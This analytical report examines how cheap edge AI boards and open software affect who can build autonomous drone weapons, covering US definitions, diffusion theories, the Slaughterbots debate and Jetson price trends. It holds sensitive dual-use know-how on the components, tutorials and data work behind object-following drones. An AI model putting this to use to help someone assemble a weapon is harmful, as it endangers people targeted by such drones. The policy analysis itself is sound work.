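# Cheap AI hardware and autonomous drone weapons: how far it lowers the barrier, and what separates a demonstration from a fielded weapon

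## What counts as an autonomous drone weapon, and who might build one

An autonomous drone weapon is an armed, uncrewed aircraft that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets with no further human action. Most armed drones in use today are not autonomous in this sense, because a pilot steers them by radio or a person picks the target. Small drones and small computers have made parts of this technology available to people outside armies, and much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, the startup Skydio developed a camera drone that follows its owner and takes pictures, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI-Powered Drone Will Follow You Around and Take Pictures*.

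In March 2024 two engineers, Luis Wenus and Robert Lukoszko, took a few hours to make a small commercial drone find and chase people, according to Live Science's *AI drone that could hunt and kill people built in just hours*. The US military has worked for years on drones it could rely on in war. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described a Pentagon drone programme with very large technology and staffing problems. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator late in 2025. It had a budget of $225 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and robots, and its planners want it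 to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Much of that money would go toward buying aircraft, so we can't tell from it how much reliable guidance software costs. Still, the gap between a few hours and several years is large, partly because the engineers and the Pentagon were building different things.

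### Three kinds of drone that people call autonomous

No international agreement defines "autonomous weapon", so much of the debate between states uses an American definition, as *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* points out. It comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, has annotated its January 2023 replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Both versions categorize weapons by who selects the target.

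A first-person-view (FPV) drone is the clearest example of a remotely piloted drone. A pilot steers it for the whole flight, using the picture from its camera, and decides what it hits. The directive doesn't cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, so it probably doesn't cover an FPV drone with no automatic functions either.

With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the target and software steers the last part of the flight. The directive classifies such a weapon as semi-autonomous. A weapon stays in that category even if software finds, tracks and ranks possible targets, times the shot and homes in, as long as an operator decides which individual target or "specific target group" it attacks, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks.

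The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". This includes weapons whose human supervisor can call off an attack but need not approve it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 text drops the word "human" before "operator", but the change seems to make little difference because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

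The instruction a person gives separates terminal guidance from an autonomous weapon. A drone that a soldier sends against one particular tank is semi-autonomous. A drone sent to attack any tank of that model is autonomous, because the glossary excludes a general class or type from the meaning of "specific target group". The camera, the computer and the flying could be identical in both cases. Autonomy in this sense depends on who chooses the target, not on how well the weapon works. By this reasoning, the people-chasing drone of 2024 would have counted as autonomous if it had looked for anyone at all and somebody had armed it, while a far more expensive military drone that homes in on a target the pilot chose would not.

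Usage in Ukraine is looser. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, found that people there often call any uncrewed machine "autonomous" if it has some automatic navigation or targeting, and that neither law nor policy defined the term. Specialists can also shift between meanings. In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" ("edge" means the software runs on the device itself, not on a distant server). Later they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements could be true if "end-to-end" means a machine that plans its own route, navigates without satellite signals, identifies a target and chooses how to strike it, since a drone could meet the Pentagon's definition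 by doing much less. But Bondar and Mande do not draw that distinction, and a reader who saw only the later sentence would overestimate what Russia has.

They also want to widen the definition to cover the command software that assigns targets to fleets of drones. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the definition to rewriting it. The narrower definition is more useful for assessing cheap hardware, because the computer on a single drone is the part small builders can buy.

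### Directive 3000.09 after NSPM-11

The American definitions may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, and review it every year after that.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. As of early December, the Pentagon does not seem to have publicly announced a new text, and Vincent's 2 December report on the new command does not mention one. The Pentagon may still have met its deadline without announcing it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex.

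Senator Gallego (2026) asked in June whether the 90-day deadline left enough time to study the danger that hastily fielded systems would pose to American troops. Price (2026), in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*, reported in October that Congress was considering some safeguards. Until a new text appears, the January 2023 definitions are the ones to use.

### The board, the model and the autopilot

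A drone that follows an object by itself combines three pieces of technology, which different people make and a builder can get separately. One is an edge AI board, a small, low-power computer sold for running trained AI models on robots, cameras and drones. The board only does the arithmetic, so it can't recognise anything without a trained model loaded onto it.

The drone recognizes objects using a trained vision model, a program containing many numbers. Training adjusts these numbers on a large collection of labelled pictures until the program's answers match the labels. For each new camera frame, the model outputs a guess at what the picture contains and where, usually with a confidence score.

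The autopilot reads the motion sensors many times a second and adjusts the motors to keep the drone level, at a constant height or on course. Anyone may download, use and change an open autopilot.

Training a model takes labelled pictures, powerful computers and experienced people, but a finished model of modest size runs on a cheap chip. A hobbyist who downloads a model avoids the work of training it, which is probably the main reason a few hours can be enough. CSIS's Ukraine study reports that Ukrainian firms also build on existing work. They start from open-source vision software, train small models on small datasets so that the result fits an inexpensive chip, and sell the chip and software together as a module for many kinds of drone.

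A model recognises only the kinds of object in its training images, and does so best in conditions like those in the images. Ukrainian developers constantly need fresh data from the front because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys. Fast-moving targets and bad weather also caused them trouble.

Armies want the computer on the drone mainly because of jamming, which blocks or disrupts the radio and satellite signals a drone depends on. The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone receives video and sends commands by radio, and a strong enough transmitter on the same frequencies drowns out both. Hills, distance and the curve of the earth can also break the link. When the link breaks, most drones fall or drift off course, according to CSIS's paper on definitions. Onboard software needs no radio link for the part of the flight it controls, so terminal guidance can finish an attack after the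 pilot has lost the picture.

Autonomy is also attractive because it could save labour. Bondar and Mande put the crew for a single FPV strike at three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer and a commander. CSIS's Ukraine study gives the training time for drones with autonomous features as 30 minutes to one day. That estimate comes from interviews with people who make and buy these drones, who have some reason to be optimistic. It also covers only the training of users, and a drone that is easier to fly is not necessarily easier to design, test or manufacture.

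### Four stages, and the test for each

A demonstration shows that something can work at least once, in conditions its makers chose. One success proves little about reliability, because a drone that works only one time in twenty may still work on its first flight. People who film their experiments also tend to post the flight that worked.

A prototype has to work repeatedly. The White House memorandum defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". To be 95 percent confident that a system works at least nine times in ten, a tester needs about 29 successes in a row, because a system that works exactly nine times in ten has just under a 5 percent chance of achieving that. The result applies only to conditions like those in the tests, so 29 successful flights over a dry field in daylight are no evidence that the system works in fog.

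A drone weapon becomes a product when it is meant for other people to buy and use. It then needs what the memorandum calls robustness, meaning it must maintain its performance in varied circumstances, including some its designers did not plan for. A workshop can tune ten drones by hand, but the thousandth unit must behave like the tenth for a user who has only the manual and the spare parts.

A fielded weapon works despite enemy countermeasures, and a force has it in quantity, issues it to trained users, and supports it with repairs and updates. The Department of Defense asks for confidence that its weapons will function "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Because the enemy keeps adapting, officials must verify before fielding that engineers can reprogram the system quickly and that somebody is monitoring changes in its surroundings.

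The Pentagon uses "fielding" in a weaker sense, which often causes confusion. It covers any operational use, even of a prototype, so a handful of experimental drones at the front would qualify. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones. It built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds that year, by CSIS's count, so the order equaled about one in 200. That is well past a demonstration, though the purchase alone does not show how the drones coped with countermeasures.

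### Six barriers and four builders

The barriers to building autonomous drone weapons are skill, money, parts, data, organisation and production. Skill is the knowledge needed to assemble and repair the drones. Money has to cover development as well as the price of each drone. Parts must be available in the numbers required, and data must include pictures and flight records that resemble the fight in which the drone will work. Organisation covers training, supply, maintenance, tactics and rules about who may strike what. Production means making many copies that behave alike. Cheap boards and free software mostly lower the barriers of skill, money and parts. A free model helps with data only as long as the enemy looks like the training pictures. Cheap hardware and free software do very little for organisation or production.

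The table compares how high each barrier to a fielded weapon is for a lone person, an armed group (a non-state organisation that uses force, such as an insurgency, terrorist network or cartel), a small state and a large state. The entries are judgments. They are firmer for states, where some documentary evidence exists, than for lone people and armed groups, where they rest on the resources such builders could plausibly gather.

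| Barrier | Lone person | Armed group | Small state | Large state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Low for a demonstration, high after that | Medium; depends on a few able members | Medium | Low |
| Money | Low for one drone, high for many | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Parts | Low in small numbers | Medium; rises with numbers | High if foreign suppliers stop selling | Medium |
| Data | High | High; lower if it already flies drones in combat | Low in wartime, high in peacetime | High in peacetime, even with money |
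| Organisation | High | Medium to high | Medium | High |
| Production | Very high | High | Medium to high | Low to medium |

Larger states do not have every advantage. A small state at war collects data every day that a large state at peace cannot buy, and Bondar and Mande warn that the United States cannot match Russia's rate of learning by deliberating. Larger states can also be harder to organise. Bondar and Mande blame slow American progress on rival systems and plans imposed from the top, and explicitly rule out a shortage of money, talent or industrial capacity. In Vincent's account, the new command's planners must also do organisational work that does not improve the drones themselves, including creating career fields for robotics, consulting Congress about legal powers and nominating a commander.

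Parts can be harder to get for a state than for a hobbyist, because a state needs so many. China has banned sales of key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine, according to CSIS's Ukraine study. Ukraine fits the "small state" column only loosely, though, because its drone industry is so large.

Builders also differ in what they would accept as a finished weapon. A large state wants thousands of drones that its own soldiers can trust. In the United States, most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver for urgent need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from both reviews. An armed group faces no such reviews, and a lone attacker who accepts failure, or does not care whom a drone hits, might be satisfied with something that an army would reject as a prototype. A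 claim that AI has "lowered the barrier" is therefore vague unless it specifies the builder, the barrier and the stage.

Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that autonomous weapons may work in the open sky or at sea, but that close combat on the ground requires judgment that no amount of data or computing power can supply. He attributes to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, among others, the opposing view that more data and computing power will eventually overcome such limits.

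## Theories of how weapons technology spreads

Researchers disagree about what slows diffusion, the spread of a technology beyond its first makers. Some writers on AI expect a weapon to spread about as fast as its parts and software do. If they are right, edge AI boards and free programs should soon put autonomous drones within reach of small states, armed groups and perhaps individuals. Many scholars of military innovation think parts and software are easier to get than factories, test ranges, trained crews and supply systems, which spread slowly however cheap the parts become. The gap between the two engineers' few hours and the Pentagon's years fits either view.

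### The case that the barrier has fallen

Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues gave an early, general version of the argument in a 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They reasoned that AI makes attacks cheaper by doing work that used to take human labour, intelligence and expertise, so more people can carry out a given kind of attack, and do it more often. Their examples included drone attacks.

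Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019) that colleagues who work on drones could build a weapon that finds and kills a chosen person "as a class project". He said the remaining barrier was mass production, and that a treaty with inspections could keep that barrier in place.

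Russell set out the reasoning more fully in a 2022 World Economic Forum article, *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*. He argued that open AI software and light onboard processors let people turn civilian drones into autonomous weapons. Once somebody has adapted the software for killing, nobody can stop others from copying it, so governments can control only the aircraft. Russell did not think small numbers of home-made autonomous weapons would be a very different threat from the piloted drones armed groups already fly, though the autonomous weapons would be harder to jam or trace. He stressed the danger of large numbers, because a small group can fly only as many piloted drones as it has pilots, while autonomous drones need no pilots.

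Russell wants manufacturers to check their customers' identities and intelligence agencies to watch for people who stockpile components or set up assembly lines. Those measures make sense only if production is still hard enough to be worth obstructing, so his claim is narrower than "anyone can build a killer drone".

He also counts only pilots in his argument about numbers. CSIS estimates that most members of an FPV crew are not pilots. Autonomy would let a group do without some of the other crew members too, but people would still have to build, store, move, repair and launch every aircraft. A group that could launch ten piloted drones could probably launch more autonomous ones, but not necessarily thousands.

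Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, goes further than Russell. He holds that only "integration" remains, meaning combining existing navigation, sensing and guidance on one small aircraft. He concedes that people still have to tell friend from enemy and see through decoys on a battlefield, but an attacker who does not care whom a drone hits needs much less autonomy.

The point about indiscriminate attackers seems right, but it applies only to the software that recognises targets. Choussat's evidence that the other components are nearly ready comes largely from separate systems that each do part of the job. Parts that work separately may fail when combined, and scholars of diffusion expect integration to cause most of the trouble.

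### Gilli and Gilli on industry and infrastructure

The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli made the best-known case for slow diffusion in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), an article in the journal Security Studies. They argued that designing and manufacturing an advanced weapon takes laboratories, test facilities and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other industries, and that using it well takes organisation and infrastructure. They tested both claims on loitering munitions, surveillance drones and uncrewed combat aircraft, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them.

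The Gillis gave examples in two shorter pieces for The Diplomat. *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) recounts how France spent almost 15 years on programmes to imitate American and Israeli surveillance drones, then bought the American Reaper in 2013. A single Reaper or Global Hawk, another large American drone, needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground, according to *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016). Israel had flown drones since the 1970s but, in their account, worked out how to exploit them fully only after its poor performance against Hezbollah in 2006. The Gillis thought that mortars and car bombs gave terrorists more for their money than drones did.

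They also forecast that only the wealthiest and most advanced countries would field drones that could change the balance of military power, and wrote that drone strikes "will not proliferate". They cited Turkey's failure to build its own version of the American Predator, and doubted Iran because of its history of showing off fake weapons.

Events have contradicted most of this. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University describe the change in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (2026). Iran, Russia and Ukraine have each made tens of thousands to millions of drones a year since 2022. In 2026 the United States made its first combat use of LUCAS, a one-way attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed-136. Turkey's TB2 is now a standard example of a large armed drone.

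The Gillis' forecast failed partly because they were thinking of aircraft that fly for many hours, report by satellite and return. A one-way drone doesn't have to return, and a short-range one needs no satellite link. Builders could also borrow far more from other industries than the Gillis expected. Horowitz and Kahn credit commercial manufacturing, advances in AI and easy access to precision guidance for how quickly countries have increased production.

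The Gillis' two mechanisms may still be sound. The countries that now make drones in great numbers have engineers, factories and, in two of the three cases, a long war to learn from. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) continued to argue, after several drone wars, that drones had not revolutionised war. The Gillis' reasoning implies that putting AI on board a cheap drone removes the need for some infrastructure, chiefly the radio link, but requires a country to build up know-how in collecting data and testing software.

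*The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* treats experience with drones as hard to transfer, but people who learn to use them in one war can teach others. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) traces such transfers and finds strong evidence for the channels through which they happen. It assigns only "moderate confidence" to the claim that AI capabilities will spread the same way, because that claim is inferred from older kinds of drone.

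### Horowitz on money and organisation

Before cheap drones became common, Horowitz had developed a broader theory, adoption capacity, which uses two quantities to predict how fast a military innovation spreads. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) list these as financial intensity, which includes the cost of each unit, and organisational capital, roughly a force's capacity to change how it works. Technology with civilian uses spreads faster than purely military technology because companies have their own reasons to copy it. If armies must reorganise to use a cheap weapon, the weapon may therefore become widespread while the way of fighting with it spreads slowly.

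The aircraft carrier is Horowitz's favourite example. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and used the aircraft mainly to spot targets for those ships. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and used carriers as floating airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed, largely because coordinating ship, aircraft and escorts is so hard.

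Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the theory to AI, which he compared to electricity or the combustion engine because it can improve many other technologies. He described two scenarios. If military AI stays close to civilian AI, it will spread quickly and the first army to use it will gain little lasting advantage. If the most useful military AI comes from defence laboratories, or only the richest countries can afford the computing power, the leading powers will pull ahead.

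Horowitz describes two scenarios for diffusion and specifies what decides between them, though a theory with two scenarios is harder to refute than a single forecast. Cheap drones with onboard AI meet most of his conditions for fast diffusion because their computing boards and much of their software come from the civilian market.

Under the organisational half of the theory, the barrier depends on how a force uses drones. An existing unit can adopt an FPV drone with terminal guidance much as it would a new munition, but replacing crewed aircraft with large numbers of cheap drones threatens the people who fly and command those aircraft. Horowitz noted that a US Air Force dominated by fighter pilots had been hesitant about drones, and he blamed bureaucratic politics for the failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could land itself on a carrier. He also warned that a swarm in combat must adapt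 as the enemy shoots parts of it down, a problem that commercial swarms might never face.

The theory predicts wide ownership and uneven use, and large established militaries may lag behind younger or more desperate ones. Some evidence from the United States supports this. Horowitz and Kahn put American spending on fielding cheap precision weapons below 0.5 percent of the defence budget. A former Army aviation officer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), chose autonomous drones as the case study for the barriers that will slow the US military's adoption of AI.

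*The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, Kreuzer's ten-year review of his own 2014 study, compares adoption-capacity theory with what happened. He found that large strategic drones had spread little and small tactical ones widely, as he had forecast. He had misjudged the spread of counter-drone technology and the rise of new exporters. Both misses concern countermeasures and supply, which change faster than armies do. The misses he admits are probably more informative than the successes, because he was grading his own forecast.

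The Hoover Institution describes a middle position, in which cheap drones can inflict heavy losses on a stronger army, but only when a force uses them in large numbers and can replace and adapt them quickly. This fits Ukraine better than either extreme. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told The Strategist that the real competition is in "the ability to produce more".

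### The exchange over "Slaughterbots"

Russell and Scharre argued publicly over several of these points before there was much evidence. In November 2017, Russell and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones use face recognition to find and kill people. Scharre called it "very much science fiction" in a critique that December. The opening of the critique is on the website of his think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017).

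He disputed four assumptions behind the plot, but not the existence of the technology. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the assumptions: that governments would mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence existed, that governments could not keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could mount large coordinated attacks. Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces long passages of their reply.

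Russell and his co-authors noted that the Switchblade, a small American loitering munition, was already in production, and they expected numbers to climb steeply once autonomy let one operator launch thousands. Production did climb steeply, but autonomy was not the main cause, since people still steer most small attack drones directly, as Choussat notes. Scharre has so far been right about the purpose of these drones, since states have used them mainly in place of artillery and cruise missiles and have not mass-produced the face-hunting micro-drones of the film.

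Their disagreement over defences has been tested most. Scharre wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the film's drones, and that the American government was already working on many other ways to stop small drones. Russell and his co-authors doubted that anyone would soon have cheap, effective defences over wide areas, noting that British countermeasures against German bombers were no more than 1.5 percent effective by the end of the Blitz. That comparison now looks too gloomy. Horowitz and Kahn write that defenders in Ukraine can often shoot down up to 80 percent of a barrage of long-range drones, and Choussat describes miles of netting over Ukrainian roads.

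But the defences are expensive. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that shooting down a Shahed-type drone often costs five to a hundred times as much as launching one. Shaheds are also far bigger than the drones in the film and fly in the open, so success against them is weak evidence of how well defences would work against tiny aircraft in a city, and the dispute remains unresolved.

Scharre was confident that governments could keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, but conceded that the means of turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons were "already too ubiquitous to stop". Critics replying to him focused instead on the market for finished weapons. They expected mass-produced micro-drones to cost less than AK-47 rifles, and guessed that the Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion could have bought millions. Nobody sells such a product in such numbers, so the price claim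 remains untested. Russell later found a case that weakens Scharre's claim about military-grade weapons. According to the UN, he writes, the Turkish-made Kargu, a drone whose maker advertises an autonomous attack mode, reached non-state forces in Libya and was used there in 2020 despite an arms embargo.

The last assumption, that terrorists could attack on a large scale, matters most for how far the barrier falls. Russell's side argued that autonomy would give small groups the reach of a state. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) cited a recent attack with 13 home-made drones on a Russian air base in Syria. He predicted larger non-state attacks, with more autonomy and eventually swarming, but none large enough to justify the phrase "weapons of mass destruction". Choussat still described attacks of mass-destruction scale as a future danger in July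 2026, so Scharre's upper limit has held for eight years. That is weak evidence about the next eight, since an attack can be feasible for a long time before anyone attempts it. The first known routine user of swarm technology in combat was a state, Ukraine, according to a 2025 Wall Street Journal report cited in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*.

They also disagreed about a ban. Scharre thought it would not stop terrorists, while Russell's side thought history supported one. States have not agreed on a ban, so its effect is untested.

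In his summary of the exchange, which CNAS published in February 2018, Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about how governments, companies and armed groups would respond. Better evidence about boards and cameras would therefore not have settled the argument, and a working home-made drone does not settle it today.

### Whether larger models help the great powers

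The 2026 article *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* accepts that cheap terminal guidance has helped weaker forces but expects that advantage to be temporary. It predicts that the next drones will carry large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which could plan a whole mission and direct the drone's vision and flight software.

The article concedes that smaller powers could afford to run such models, but argues that they would lack "context", its term for up-to-date information about the battlefield from satellites, aircraft and intelligence agencies. The United States and China have far more of this information than anyone else. In 2024, for example, the American military's data system, Maven, drew on 179 live feeds.

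This is a version of Horowitz's second scenario, with sensor data instead of computing power as the scarce resource. It is plausible for long-range strikes, where a drone has to find a target that nobody nearby can see. It is less convincing for short-range drones, because a soldier a few kilometres away supplies the context by choosing the target. The argument also depends on the drone receiving fresh data in flight despite jamming. The article suggests directional optical links as a way round jamming, but does not show that they work in combat. It also leaves out the data that a small state at war gathers for itself.

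### Predictions that would tell the theories apart

Much of the usual evidence does not help us choose between these theories. Russell and Scharre both expected hobbyists to be able to make a crude autonomous drone, and nothing in the Gillis' or Horowitz's work rules it out. Forecasts without a firm date are also hard to test. Choussat says cheap swarms may become universally available in 5, 10 or 15 years, so no failure in the near future would refute him. Trends are more useful than single events, especially trends in who succeeds and what stops the others.

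The table shows what each position implies for cheap drones with onboard AI. Some entries extend the original reasoning, since the Gillis and Horowitz first developed their theories for other aircraft and weapons.

| What to look for | Russell and Choussat | Gilli and Gilli | Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fields the drones in quantity | Small states, and later armed groups | Rich states with advanced arms industries | Many states; the best users are those that reorganise |
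| Time from demonstration to quantity | Shrinks as boards and software get cheaper | Stays long, because manufacturing experience builds up slowly | Short where drones fit existing units, long where they displace them |
| What stops failed projects | A missing component that the market soon supplies | Poor testing, manufacturing or support | Too little money, or an organisation that resists change |
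| Attacks by armed groups | The number of drones outgrows the number of pilots | Attacks stay small, and other weapons stay better value | Cheap commercial types spread; coordinated swarms lag |
| Enemy countermeasures | Onboard software gives a lasting advantage | Simple defences cancel much of the gain | The side that adapts its organisation faster gains |
| The American lead | Matters little against cheap mass attacks | Lasts | Shrinks if the technology stays commercial and the US is slow to change |

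The third row is probably the most useful. If builders who have the parts and software still fail because they lack test data, quality control or trained people, cheaper boards will not help them much. If they fail because one sensor is too heavy or expensive, the next generation of consumer electronics may be all they need.

State sponsors make it harder to judge how much cheap hardware helps armed groups. Russell points out that stopping groups from converting civilian drones does little good if they can get autonomous weapons straight from a manufacturer. A group that receives finished drones from a government may launch a large attack without the skills or factories that the Gillis describe, and its success would be evidence about the government's industry. To test whether cheap hardware has lowered the barrier for the group, an observer has to know who built the drones, who wrote the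 software and who trained the crew.

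## Prices, open software and parts found in recovered drones

If cheap parts determine how fast autonomous drones spread, price lists should show the barrier falling, and the parts that lowered it should turn up in wrecked drones. Price lists are good evidence of what parts cost but weak evidence of the skill needed to use them. Finding a part in a wreck proves that somebody put it in a weapon, but seldom proves what it did.

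### Board prices and performance, 2019 to 2026

NVIDIA, the American chipmaker, sells its Jetson edge AI boards mainly to people who build robots, smart cameras and civilian drones. Investigators have found Jetson hardware in several Russian weapons, so Jetson prices are a reasonable guide to what someone building an AI-guided drone might pay for its computer.

The first entry-level kit, the Jetson Nano, cost $99 in 2019, according to NVIDIA's *Jetson Nano Brings AI Computing to Everyone*. Its successor, the Jetson Orin Nano, cost $499 in 2023, according to NVIDIA's *Develop AI-Powered Robots, Smart Vision Systems, and More*. In December 2024 NVIDIA halved the price to $249 and used a software update to raise the advertised speed by two-thirds on the same hardware. The update also raised the chip's maximum power draw from 15 to 25 watts, which matters on a small aircraft with a small battery.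 In July 2026 the price rose to $399, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*. NVIDIA's shop page, *Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit*, lists the same price.

| Date | Price of the entry-level kit | Advertised speed (trillion calculations a second) | Speed on 16-bit numbers (trillion a second) | 16-bit speed per dollar (billion a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
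| 2019 | $99 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 4.8 |
| 2023 | $499 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| December 2024 | $249 | 67 | 17 | 68 |
| July 2026 | $399 | 67 | 17 | 43 |

Measured on 16-bit numbers, a dollar buys about nine times as much computing in 2026 as in 2019. Computing per dollar rose about 14-fold by the end of 2024, then fell by more than a third. Dividing the advertised speeds by the prices gives a 35-fold gain, mostly because the units changed. The 2019 speed counts calculations on 16-bit numbers, as Pirzada noted at the time in *NVIDIA Announces The Jetson Nano*. The later speeds count calculations on 8-bit whole numbers, which are easier, and assume that the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers inside a trained model are zero. That assumption doubles the rating, as NVIDIA explained in 2022, but doesn't help a model that lacks the right pattern of zeros.

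These ratings are maximums, and real programs run slower. NVIDIA advertised the Orin Nano as up to 80 times as fast as the Nano, but when it compared the two on a set of vision models in 2022, the average gain was 30-fold. After the 2024 update, seven vision models ran 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast as before. Multiplied together, these gains make the 2026 kit nearly 50 times as fast as the 2019 one for four times the price, or about 12 times the speed per dollar. The calculation is rough because the tests used different models. It also ignores inflation, and adjusting for that would make the improvement slightly larger. Even so, a nine- to twelvefold gain in seven years is large.

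More speed helps only if the task needs it. In NVIDIA's 2019 tests, the $99 board detected objects in small images 39 times a second, while the Raspberry Pi 3, a popular hobby computer, did so once a second. On images with nearly six times as many pixels, the board slowed to 8 a second. Much of the speed gained since then goes to larger models and to bigger images, in which a program can pick out smaller or more distant things. The 2019 board was probably already enough to follow a single large object close by in good light. That fits Russell's remark in the same year that colleagues could build such a weapon as a class project, and it suggests that falling prices since 2019 have done less for the simplest demonstrations than for anything harder.

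Since 2019 the price of a new entry-level kit has quadrupled. The 2026 increases covered the whole Jetson range and doubled the price of some modules. NVIDIA gave no reason for them, but industry observers blame the cost of memory chips. CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026) had reported in April that the company was retiring several older modules early because their type of memory had become scarce. In a robotics forum thread, *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, one regular user wrote that the new prices put some boards out of reach of students and hobbyists, and asked what others were using instead.

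The price increase also applies to bulk orders. The bare module that manufacturers build into their own products now costs $399 each in orders of a thousand or more, the same as the complete kit a student would buy. Ten thousand modules would cost about $4 million at list price, up from $3 million. The next entry-level board is due in the first half of 2027, and NVIDIA (2026) has not given its price. NVIDIA rates it at 78 trillion calculations a second, only a sixth more than the current board, but says it runs models twice as fast, which is another reason not to rely on ratings.

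Whether a $399 board is cheap depends on the drone that carries it. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a CSIS study (Bondar, 2026), puts the reported initial cost of the Molniya, a Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood, at about $300. It puts the cost of a version with better cameras and a satellite link at about $5,000. The Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian loitering munition, costs around $50,000. The board would more than double the price of the simplest Molniya and add less than one percent to the price of a Lancet.

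Bondar also writes that every mass-produced Molniya has some automatic homing. If the $300 figure is right, that homing can't depend on a $399 computer. By her account, it steers toward an object the operator has already locked onto, without recognising what the object is, so a much weaker chip could do the job. Cheap computing has clearly spread furthest in this kind of homing, called terminal guidance. Software that finds and identifies a target by itself needs more computing power, which is still expensive compared with the cheapest airframes.

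### The skills that boards and open software replaced

Before kits like these, anyone who wanted a small machine to recognise objects had to know how to design a neural network, train it on powerful computers, shrink it to fit a small chip and write the low-level code that connects a camera to a processor. Most of that now comes with the board or as a free download. NVIDIA shipped the 2019 kit with an operating system and the standard AI programming tools. One free lesson gets a beginner to a working recognition program in a couple of hours, using models that other people trained. Another, called "Two Days to a Demo", covers retraining a model on new pictures. NVIDIA also published plans for a small wheeled robot, with under $250 of parts, that its owner can teach to follow people or household objects. By 2024 the company had almost 50 tutorials. Open autopilots also give builders ready-made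 flight control.

The kits did much less to reduce the work of preparing data. In NVIDIA's retraining example, one pass through 200,000 pictures from a public collection took between one and three and a half hours on the cheap board. As few as two to five passes can give usable results, so the computing takes a night or so. Labelling a new collection of that size at one picture every five seconds would take one person about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, after somebody had taken the pictures. A project that retrains an existing model may need far fewer pictures.

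Testing is another skill the lessons do not teach. They end with a demonstration, and a beginner who gets that far has no reason to know how often the program fails or in what conditions. They also teach recognition on a desk or on a slow wheeled robot, where a mistake does little harm. A drone builder has to make the vision program and the autopilot work together on an aircraft that shakes, tilts and changes height, an integration problem that Choussat treats as the last remaining step.

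Drone makers can buy some of the production skill they need. NVIDIA sells the bare module for use in products that a company plans to manufacture. The module needs a carrier board to supply its power and connections, and more than 20 firms are building carrier boards, finished systems or software for the 2027 module. None of this covers producing the drone itself.

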